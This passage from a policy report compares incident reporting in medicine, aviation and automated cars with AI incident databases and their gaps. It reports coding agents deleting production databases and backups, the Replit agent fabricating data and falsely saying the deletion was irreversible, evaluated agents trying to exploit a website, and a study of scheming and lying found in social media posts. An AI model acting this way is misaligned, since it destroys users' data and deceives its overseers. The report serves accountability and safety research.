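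Legal duties do better, but many reports still miss their deadlines. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to MedTech Dive's summary, manufacturers filed 71% on time, 4.5% up to five months late and 9.1% later still. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. The BMJ's press release puts the number of reports that missed the deadline at more than 1.2 million, but that total must include those without usable dates. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late.

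Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could prevent many of them by taking action against a few companies. Everhart and colleagues recommend more active enforcement. Their study can't show how many events the manufacturers never reported.

### Three separate jobs in aviation

In aviation, different organisations collect confidential reports, investigate accidents and order repairs.

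Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report hazards and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which compares nine safety-critical industries, describes ASRS as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. ASRS has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use a report to punish anyone. NASA publishes what it learns about hazards, but it has no authority to make airlines change anything.

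The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and gives a reliable account of their causes. It has no regulatory authority, so the FAA can reject its recommendations. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases have no such investigators. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests that a similar board would be useful for finding the root causes of significant AI incidents.

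In aviation, the FAA makes action mandatory by issuing an airworthiness directive. It does this when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or other part, and that condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. The directive specifies what operators must inspect, replace or stop doing, and by when. Nobody may operate an affected product without complying, and each flight in breach is a separate violation. An operator that prefers another solution needs the FAA's approval.

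This is very close to how CISA's catalog works. The FAA makes one finding about a design, and the finding binds everyone who flies it, including airlines whose own aircraft have never had the problem. The duty falls on the user of the product, as it does on federal agencies under CISA's catalog, although the manufacturer usually develops the repair.

The FAA issued mandatory orders within days of each Boeing 737 MAX crash, but the first order did not prevent the second crash. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led the flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to add instructions for handling this failure to the flight manual. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The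 FAA grounded the type three days later. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, under a new directive that required different software.

The first directive was legally binding and came quickly, but it left the faulty software in place and relied on pilots to overcome it in an emergency. A mandate can ensure that people carry out a remedy without ensuring that the remedy is the right one.

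Reporting in aviation can be far more complete than in medicine. The FAA receives reports of an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft (cited in the longer version of Wei and Heim, 2025). One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. A bird strike is also easier to recognise than a drug reaction because it tends to leave a dent or a dead bird, and several people with different employers may notice it.

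### Crashes of automated cars

The closest precedent for AI is an order by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving or helping to drive. It distinguishes automated driving systems, which are used in robotaxis and can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, from "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver must watch the road. Millions of private cars have Level 2 systems.

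NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, applies only to the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers, robotaxi developers and suppliers such as Nvidia. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if it fails. A company must therefore report a crash even if the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

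A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck, or an air bag went off. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also covers crashes that leave a vehicle in need of towing. Companies report less severe crashes of automated driving systems once a month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report a crash if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit something, so the exemption mostly covers small bumps in which someone else ran into the automated car.

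As with drugs, an allegation is enough to require a report. The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears about the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has checked the facts. A company that doesn't report fully and truthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

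NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes how the 2025 amendment reduced the reporting requirements. Companies no longer have to file a report in months when they have nothing to report, usually only one company reports each crash, and there is a new damage threshold for minor crashes. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes the agency's chief counsel as saying the changes would help manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process". Dropping empty and duplicate reports probably does the public very little harm. The damage threshold loses some information, since repeated minor crashes can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

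The duty to report crashes to NHTSA runs for three years from April 2025, and the agency also needs the White House budget office's approval to collect the data. Truck Driver News reports that NHTSA has asked the office to reinstate that approval for three years. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting "essential" to the agency's work.

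The crash figures are hard to compare between companies. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash will also report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. This difference matters most for Level 2 systems, because owners may never mention that the system was on.

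California requires companies that test automated cars to report collisions, and it publishes the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records as a benchmark for the AI Incident Database, which depends largely on news coverage. The database had 75 incidents with automated vehicles over more than ten years, and the reports came an average of 170 days after the event.

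### Recalls by software update

Crash reports help NHTSA decide what to investigate, but they don't oblige anyone to repair a car. That duty comes from an older law, which requires a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect in its vehicles to notify the owners and fix it for free. If the manufacturer disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. By 2023 the agency had used the crash data to encourage several voluntary recalls of automated driving equipment, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The firm adds that the industry disputed whether the recall rules apply to prototypes still in testing.

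One such recall followed a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. In early November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

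The recall took five weeks, but the reporting system was not the only reason it happened that quickly. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and California had suspended the company's permits before the recall. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports.

The case resembles a failure of a frontier model more than anything in medicine or aviation does. The car's software made a bad decision in a situation that its designers hadn't handled properly. No part of the car had broken, and nobody had attacked it. Every other car with the same software could have done the same, so one event was enough to justify changing all 950 cars, which Cruise could do with a software update.

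Other recalls have taken much longer. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, after 11 crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles, the earliest in January 2018. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023, nearly six years after that first crash, and sent an update meant to keep drivers more attentive. Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was good enough, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

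The delay is easier to understand given what NHTSA had to show. Tesla's drivers were supposed to be watching the road, so each crash could have been the driver's fault, whereas Cruise had no driver to blame. The later inquiry is also a rare example of someone checking that a fix works, which is the last of the six steps from detection to repair.

### Wei and Heim's seven dimensions

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and described each system along seven dimensions. The table uses these dimensions to compare three of the systems above.

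| Dimension | ASRS | Drug makers' reports | NHTSA's crash order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Accountability | Accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation workers to NASA | Companies to the FDA | Named companies to NHTSA |
| Type of incident | Mainly safety | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses | Suspected harm | Crashes |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory |
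| Reporter's identity | Removed | Known to the FDA | Public |
| What can follow | Publication | Publication, investigation, regulatory action | Publication, investigation, regulatory action |

A reporting system's policy goal shapes most of the other choices in its design. A system meant for learning should attract as many candid reports as possible, and people are less candid when a report can lead to a fine. A system meant for accountability must identify who was responsible and be able to act on that. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, and suggest that a government that wants both may have to set up more than one.

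The paper's longer version classifies 28 systems. Twelve of the 13 that aren't meant for learning can lead to regulatory action, compared with only two of the 15 that are, both run by the FAA. This difference is partly true by definition, since a system that can lead to penalties looks like one meant for accountability. Still, it suggests that it would be hard to use a single AI registry both to get people to report their own failures frankly and to force repairs.

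Learning systems also record incidents that a duty to report only serious harm would exclude. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

A duty to report can also prevent harm without any order to repair. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

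The framework is of limited use for explaining how to force repairs. Wei and Heim define "regulatory action" as negative consequences for a company, such as fines. An airworthiness directive doesn't fit this definition well, because it binds every airline that flies that type of aircraft, including those that did nothing wrong. The framework also covers whether an authority can investigate a report, but not how much evidence it needs before it can conclude that the product is at fault. That matters in cases like Tesla's, where the driver could also have been to blame. Because Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting, their comparison is a good guide to what such systems have in common, but it can't show which features made them succeed.

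### What made reports lead to action

In all three fields, reports led to mandatory action only when they reached a regulator responsible for deciding how to respond. The ASRS has more than 2 million reports and an excellent reputation, but airlines have to make changes only when the FAA requires them. It also helps if the regulator is required to review the reports it receives. The FDA must screen its reports and publish the safety signals it finds, which allowed outsiders to count the roughly 190 still open.

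The regulator also has to know which product failed and which others are like it. Drug report forms have a field for the lot number, crash reports include the vehicle's identification number, and an airworthiness directive lists the type it covers. The more alike the copies of a product are, the more a regulator can infer about the rest from a single case. Cruise's cars all ran the same software, so NHTSA could learn something about all of them from one crash. Patients differ even when their pills are identical, which is one reason the FDA needs many reports and often several years. For software, the version matters as much as the name, but NHTSA lets companies ask to keep the version of their automation system out of the public data.

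Finally, the regulator needs the power to compel both reports and repairs. When it was unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, some gave NHTSA misleading answers or denied that a problem concerned safety, as Wei and Heim recount. One of them later recalled its cars for that same problem. The power to order a repair matters even when the regulator doesn't use it. Cruise and Tesla both recalled their vehicles "voluntarily", but NHTSA could have ordered them to.

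## What do today's AI incident databases record?

People who keep records of AI failures work mostly from news stories and other public documents, which often leave out the exact model. Companies don't have to tell them anything. They seldom know as much as NHTSA and Cruise did after the Cruise crash in San Francisco, when NHTSA knew whose software had been driving and Cruise knew which other cars ran it.

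### Collections built from public reports

Anyone can submit a report, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice, to the AI Incident Database. If an editor decides that the report describes an event already in the database, the editor attaches it to that incident. Otherwise, the editor creates a new incident with its own number. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that a later lawsuit about the same event is added to the existing incident as another report.

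To create an incident record, an editor needs a specific event, harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. An AI system must also have helped to cause the harm, which means that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Editors normally file a laboratory demonstration of an attack as an "issue", a separate category for hazards that haven't yet led to an event.

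The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. The editors use "alleged" because they record public allegations and don't rule on whether they are true. They may accept an event when nobody knows the exact model, but Atherton and McGregor tell them not to guess the developer.

In mid-November 2026, the newest incident on the front page of the AI Incident Database was number 1828. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that editors added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. Atherton's later *AI Incident Roundup* reports 148 from May to July, and incident numbers rose by another 210 in the three and a half months after that. Part of this growth may come from editors catching up on old cases, since one of the November additions is a Taiwanese romance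 scam that began in 2022.

As of early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Software produces the individual entries without editors. It takes articles from a news service, groups those about the same event, and uses AI to write a summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident or hazard. Each entry also has a date and labels for things like the industry, the groups affected, the type of harm and the AI system's task, but no field for the developer or the model.

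Many of the hazards are only warnings. Of the nine entries dated December 2, 2026, the monitor classed three as incidents. Five of the other six reported warnings from officials or public figures. One was an interview in which Elon Musk said AI could drive humanity to extinction, which the monitor labelled with the harm type "Physical (death)". The interview does not seem to fit the OECD's own definition of a hazard.

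Curators of the AIAAIC Repository gather public reports of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, and the public can also submit cases. To be included, an event must have become public and have at least the potential to cause harm. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of documentation practices, found that AIAAIC recorded the year of an event and the system's operator, while the AI Incident Database had more detailed fields, including start and end dates and the system's developer. AIAAIC's reporting form is still the shorter of the two, with ten fields compared with 19 in the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

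MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's records by severity, cause, type of risk and the risk level they would have under the EU AI Act. It has no events of its own. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give its size in March 2026 as 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents.

### Collections built for security and engineering

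The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) lists weaknesses in AI systems, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Contributors submit the vulnerabilities, and each gets an identifier and can have several reports attached. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on the site, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, the latest two from 2025. A collection this small can't cover much of what goes wrong. One of the 2025 reports describes a model that classifies text as positive or negative and gave biased readings of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]". The report gives the model's full name, "distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english", which is far more precise than most news stories.

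MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems, such as poisoning, which corrupts the data that a model learns from. Defenders use ATLAS to work out how an attacker might proceed. The same technique may work on many models, so an entry doesn't need to name a particular one. MITRE also collects incident reports. Its reporting form has 53 fields and is the longest of the twelve forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed.

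The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to recording how a failure happened. Besides the harm, it has fields for what triggered the failure, how far the agent acted without approval, which safeguards were in place, whether the agent or an attacker got past them, and what anyone did to repair the problem. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and other incident databases, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to the 487 records by merging duplicates. They left out another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source.

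An engineer should ask those questions, but the public sources often lack the answers. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether the safeguards worked. A field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. The registry's makers can't fill many of these gaps by adding fields, because much of the missing information is available only to the companies that ran the agents.

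Longpre and colleagues designed their reporting form, FLARE-AI, to collect better information from the start and to feed other databases. Someone reporting a flaw first answers a few questions about its type, and the form then shows only the fields that apply. The form has 17 to 30 fields, six of them required. The software turns the answers into a standard report, which the person can keep or send to several developers and databases at once.

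They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

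### One deleted database, three records

At least three of the collections record the Replit deletion. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent at the time and described the event on social media, according to Fortune (2025). The deleted database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Agent Incident Registry |
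|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Incident 1152 | None on the entry | AIR-2025-0061 |
| Loss | "Significant" | "Permanent" | Harm that really occurred |
| Kind of AI | Coding assistant, agent | Content generation, chatbot | Semi-autonomous agent |

The most serious disagreement is about whether the data loss was permanent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* notes that the agent wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion, which delayed the recovery. A recovery would mean that the loss was not entirely permanent. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions that the agent fabricated data but not that it made a false claim about recovery, and its AI-written explanation refers to "permanent data loss". An authority that set deadlines by severity might set different ones for the two versions.

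The OECD's labels for the AI system's task, content generation and chatbots, also omit the most important fact, that the agent could run commands on a live database. Kumar and colleagues cite this ability to explain their label, "semi-autonomous". The agent issued several consequential commands without anyone approving each one, though within a task that Lemkin had given it.

Neither the OECD nor the AI Incident Database records which model Replit's agent was running on, and the fields Kumar and colleagues describe don't include a model version. If the fault lay in the model, nobody could use these records to find other products that run on the same model.

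Sometimes the model's name does become public. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, and all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which PocketOS was using through the coding tool Cursor. The OECD records the model's name only in the text of the summary, so someone looking for every failure of Opus 4.6 would have to search the text of all the summaries and would miss any that used a different name.

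In other cases the source withholds the name for good reason. In Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database, agents that the testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating in October 2026 tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory told Epoch that the agents were publicly available frontier models. Epoch's report names neither the models nor their developers, because Epoch hadn't verified which models they were and didn't want to blame the wrong one. The record therefore doesn't identify the models, which is what a developer would most need to know.

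### Labels for causes and labels for harms

Users can search an incident database only by the labels its editors have applied. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues that the usefulness of these labels limits how much a database can help prevent repeat incidents. The sets of labels, called taxonomies, are used to answer two different questions.

Some taxonomies classify why an event happened. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that caused the failure, and marks each label "known" or "potential". MIT's causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after release. Other taxonomies classify the harm. One from Georgetown's CSET separates tangible harms, such as injury or lost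 money, from intangible ones. It also separates harms that have happened from those that might. Sidhu and colleagues also put MIT's list of seven risk domains and 24 subdomains in this group.

The division isn't always clear. MIT's tracker puts the Replit deletion in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", which describes a fault more than a harm. Its causal labels for the same event are "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". The labels are reasonable, but they would fit thousands of failures with nothing else in common. An engineer would want to know whether the model misread the instruction, Replit should have kept the agent away from live data, or both, because each problem needs a different fix.

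The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues think this can be useful, since each taxonomy covers a different aspect of an event. But they add that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records have only the basic fields. A search by cause will therefore miss many relevant events because no one has labelled them.

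Even trained people often disagree about the labels. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents. For ratings on a scale, MIT measured their agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the two ratings. If one reviewer rates a harm 2 and the other 3, that counts as 1, but ratings of 1 and 4 count as 9. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The reviewers scored 0.31 on the severity of harm, so their disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. They agreed more on the EU AI Act's risk levels, scoring 0.56.

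MIT then compared eight language models' labels with those the reviewers settled on after discussion. Four models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After MIT added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies.

This is encouraging for a task that people can't do at scale, but the comparison favors the models. Discussion had presumably removed some mistakes from the labels MIT used to score the models, while MIT scored each reviewer against another reviewer's first attempt. A model no more reliable than one reviewer could therefore score higher. MIT also wrote the clarifications after studying errors on the same ten incidents, and it plans to reserve a separate set for later checks.

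Nobody has measured how consistently different people label the incidents in the Agent Incident Registry. One curator made or settled the labels, and a second person checked all of them but could see the curator's answers. Kumar and colleagues mark 113 records as debatable because it is unclear whether the agent itself acted. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and that an independent process for corrections was not yet running when they froze the data.

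### Why the totals don't compare

The number of entries in a database doesn't measure how much harm it has found. The OECD's monitor has more than ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but its total includes warnings that the AI Incident Database would leave out. The AI Incident Database counts the scam in Taiwan, which prosecutors say defrauded more than 20,000 people, as one incident. The Agent Incident Registry likewise gives a whole malware campaign one record, but it also records flaws that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. The AI Incident Database would probably file most of those flaws as issues.

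Adding the totals together would be worse, because the collections overlap. The MIT tracker contains the AI Incident Database's events, and the Agent Incident Registry used incident databases as sources. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rule on whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, or on how to count one model's failures across many products.

Comparisons over time within a single collection are also risky. When editors of the AI Incident Database merge two names for the same company, the company's incident count can jump without any new event. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits. It has no clear connection to how often people use AI or how often AI fails.

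### What a binding list would need from them

Every entry in CISA's catalog has an identifier, evidence and a fix. The table compares four of the AI collections on these points and on whether they record the model version.

| | Stable identifier | Model version | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Number for each event | As a tag, if a source gives it | Public sources, including allegations | Responses, if known |
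| OECD monitor | None on the entry | Sometimes in the summary | News articles | No field |
| AVID | Number for each vulnerability or report | Full model name in the film example | Link to a source | None in the film example |
| Agent Incident Registry | Number that nobody reassigns | No field described | Source and quotation | Field for repairs |

The other collections are even further from what a binding list needs. AIAAIC numbers its entries, but it records controversies, which may not involve a fault anyone could repair. The MIT tracker can't supply a model name that the AI Incident Database lacks. ATLAS would help describe an attack, but the techniques it lists are too general to order anyone to fix. FLARE-AI could supply well-organised reports, but someone else would have to confirm and publish them.

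A binding list would need an identifier for each flaw, which most of these databases don't provide. A CVE number identifies a flaw, however many times attackers use it, whereas an AI Incident Database number identifies an event. If one flaw in a model caused it to wipe three companies' databases, the list would need one number for the flaw and a way to link all three events to it. AVID has this structure but very few entries. The AI Incident Database has something similar in its "variants", which are events that involve the same system and have similar causes and harms. Atherton and McGregor advise editors not to call an event a variant if they don't know which system was involved, so a missing model name also makes it harder to recognise a repeat.

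Versions are harder to track, because a company can change a product substantially and keep its name. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) suggests keeping registries of AI systems and linking incident reports to them. An editor could then look up which system an organisation was running when the failure happened, if the organisation had kept its entry up to date. Turri also proposes a compulsory federal repository, with first-hand reports that officials could investigate, since today's records rest mostly on what outsiders have published.

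The biggest gap in these collections is the lack of remedies. Unlike CISA, none of them requires a remedy before accepting an entry. The AI Incident Database records "responses", which can be a model update or a new restriction on access, but also a fine, a refund or an apology. It tags the Replit deletion "Responded", but another company with a similar agent couldn't learn from that tag alone what to change.

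## Which AI failures never reach a database?

Editors can do nothing about a failure that nobody recorded, whereas they can correct a badly labelled record later. Isaak Mengesha and colleagues conclude in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* that the public databases capture only a fraction of the harm AI does. The rest is lost at one of the six filters between a harm and a database entry.

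### How small losses multiply

In an invented example, a city uses a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit. Over a year, the chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 people that they don't qualify.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The person finds out that the answer was wrong | 60% | 600 |
| Attribution | The person realises that the chatbot made the mistake | 40% | 240 |
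| Recording | Someone saves the conversation and still has it later | 50% | 120 |
| Disclosure | The person shows it to a journalist or posts it online | 20% | 24 |
| Capture | A database picks up the story | 50% | 12 |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition of an incident | 75% | 9 |

Even the harshest filter lets one case in five through, yet fewer than one in 100 survive all six. The editors might then file all nine as a single incident, since the same chatbot made the same mistake each time. ("Attribution" here only means recognising that AI was at fault. Working out which model it was is a harder job.)

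If another kind of failure also happened 1,000 times a year, but was so dramatic that 90% of cases passed each filter, about 531 would reach the database. Someone comparing the totals would think this failure was 59 times as common as the chatbot's mistake, even though both happen equally often.

Harms are most likely to reach a database if they are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously due to AI, and if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a US chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. Algorithmic bias is less likely to be recorded, because it often comes to light only through a lawsuit or an academic survey. Slow harm spread over many people rarely gets recorded. For this, Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where English isn't the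 main language, that marks down everyone in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. This ranking is a judgement, since measuring what share of harms are recorded would require knowing about the unrecorded ones.

Which failures get recorded depends on a small number of people. Of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 84% came from 123 named contributors. Most of them seem to send in articles they happen to come across.

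### Separating harm from use

Because of these filters, the number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share recorded

Exposure is how much people use the system in ways that could cause the harm. In the housing example, the database might hold 18 cases the next year instead of nine. The count could have doubled because twice as many people used the chatbot, because an update made it wrong twice as often, or only because a newspaper campaign persuaded twice as many victims to come forward. The count would be the same in each case, but only the update calls for an urgent repair to the chatbot.

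How a database groups its sources can also change the count. The OECD's software looks for articles about the same event within a moving four-day window, so it may count a story that returns to the news a month later as a second incident.

To separate harm from exposure, Mengesha and colleagues first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. They then estimate total harm and total exposure for two periods. If an authoritative source exists, such as compulsory crash reports, they use it. Otherwise they combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. Incident databases provide only a minimum for total harm.

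The change in harm per use is then:

(harm in period 2 / harm in period 1) ÷ (exposure in period 2 / exposure in period 1)

Combining this with the change in exposure gives four possible verdicts.

| | Exposure growing | Exposure shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating: keep watching | Receding: continue as before |

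A constant bias cancels out when researchers compare two periods, as it does in the ratio that analysts use for drug reports. It doesn't cancel if people become more willing to report failures, or journalists more interested in them, from one year to the next, which is quite likely with AI.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study concerns US users who sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Its question is in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, such thoughts or acts in 2024 and in 2025.

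The incident databases were little help. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. A language model estimated that the twelve records described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of these cases came from two records that summarised a widespread problem, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

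Mengesha and colleagues turned instead to figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. The company reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also compared how often its models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations on the subject. From these figures, they estimated a failure rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They assumed that other companies' chatbots had the same rates. They also estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

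| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

On these estimates, total harm rose by about two thirds while the average conversation became a lot safer, so the verdict is "mitigating". The researchers tested this verdict by running many simulations in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The verdict was "mitigating" in 58.6% of the simulations, "escalating" in 9.8%, and unclear in 31.6%.

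NHTSA's crash reports gave a firmer result for automated cars, with 91% of the simulations coming out as "mitigating". Recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

The chatbot result depends heavily on OpenAI's figures, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by failure rates derived from them. The fall in harm per conversation is therefore the improvement that OpenAI measured in its own models, applied to the whole market. The absolute numbers are even less reliable, because OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations. If ordinary ones go better, the figure of 4 million is too high. The yearly totals also don't show that all of the assumed improvement came after July 2025.

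Deliberate misuse is harder to study in this way because attackers don't disclose how often they try and fail. Mengesha and colleagues could not reach a conclusion about deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms.

### Looking for incidents in public posts

People often post a screenshot when an AI system does something alarming, and many of these cases never make the news. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used such posts to look for scheming, which news-based databases tend to miss. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a system's developers or users intend. It also counts related behaviour, such as disobeying an explicit instruction or lying about whether a task was finished.

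They collected posts from the social network X between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026, and filtered them in four steps:

- A keyword search found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI and some sign of trouble or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat.
- A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
- A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. That score requires a transcript or screenshot, and an ordinary error must be a less plausible explanation than scheming or something related to it.
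- Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

On 52 test posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers' consensus (a kappa of 0.77) slightly more than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.70). Comparing the model with a consensus gives it an advantage, as in MIT's test of automatic labelling. Most of the evidence is also fairly modest, since nearly three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

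The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so more complaining about AI doesn't explain the whole increase. These comparisons partly correct for changes in the share of incidents recorded, but not for changes in how many people were using agents, and several popular agents came out during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents, or a change in what people choose to post, could explain the rise.

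Public posts have other limits as evidence. Someone can fake a screenshot. A genuine one may show an agent that misunderstood its instructions, which the researchers say could explain several of the most harmful events they found. X also has many users who are programmers or AI enthusiasts, while people who work under confidentiality rules often can't post what they see.

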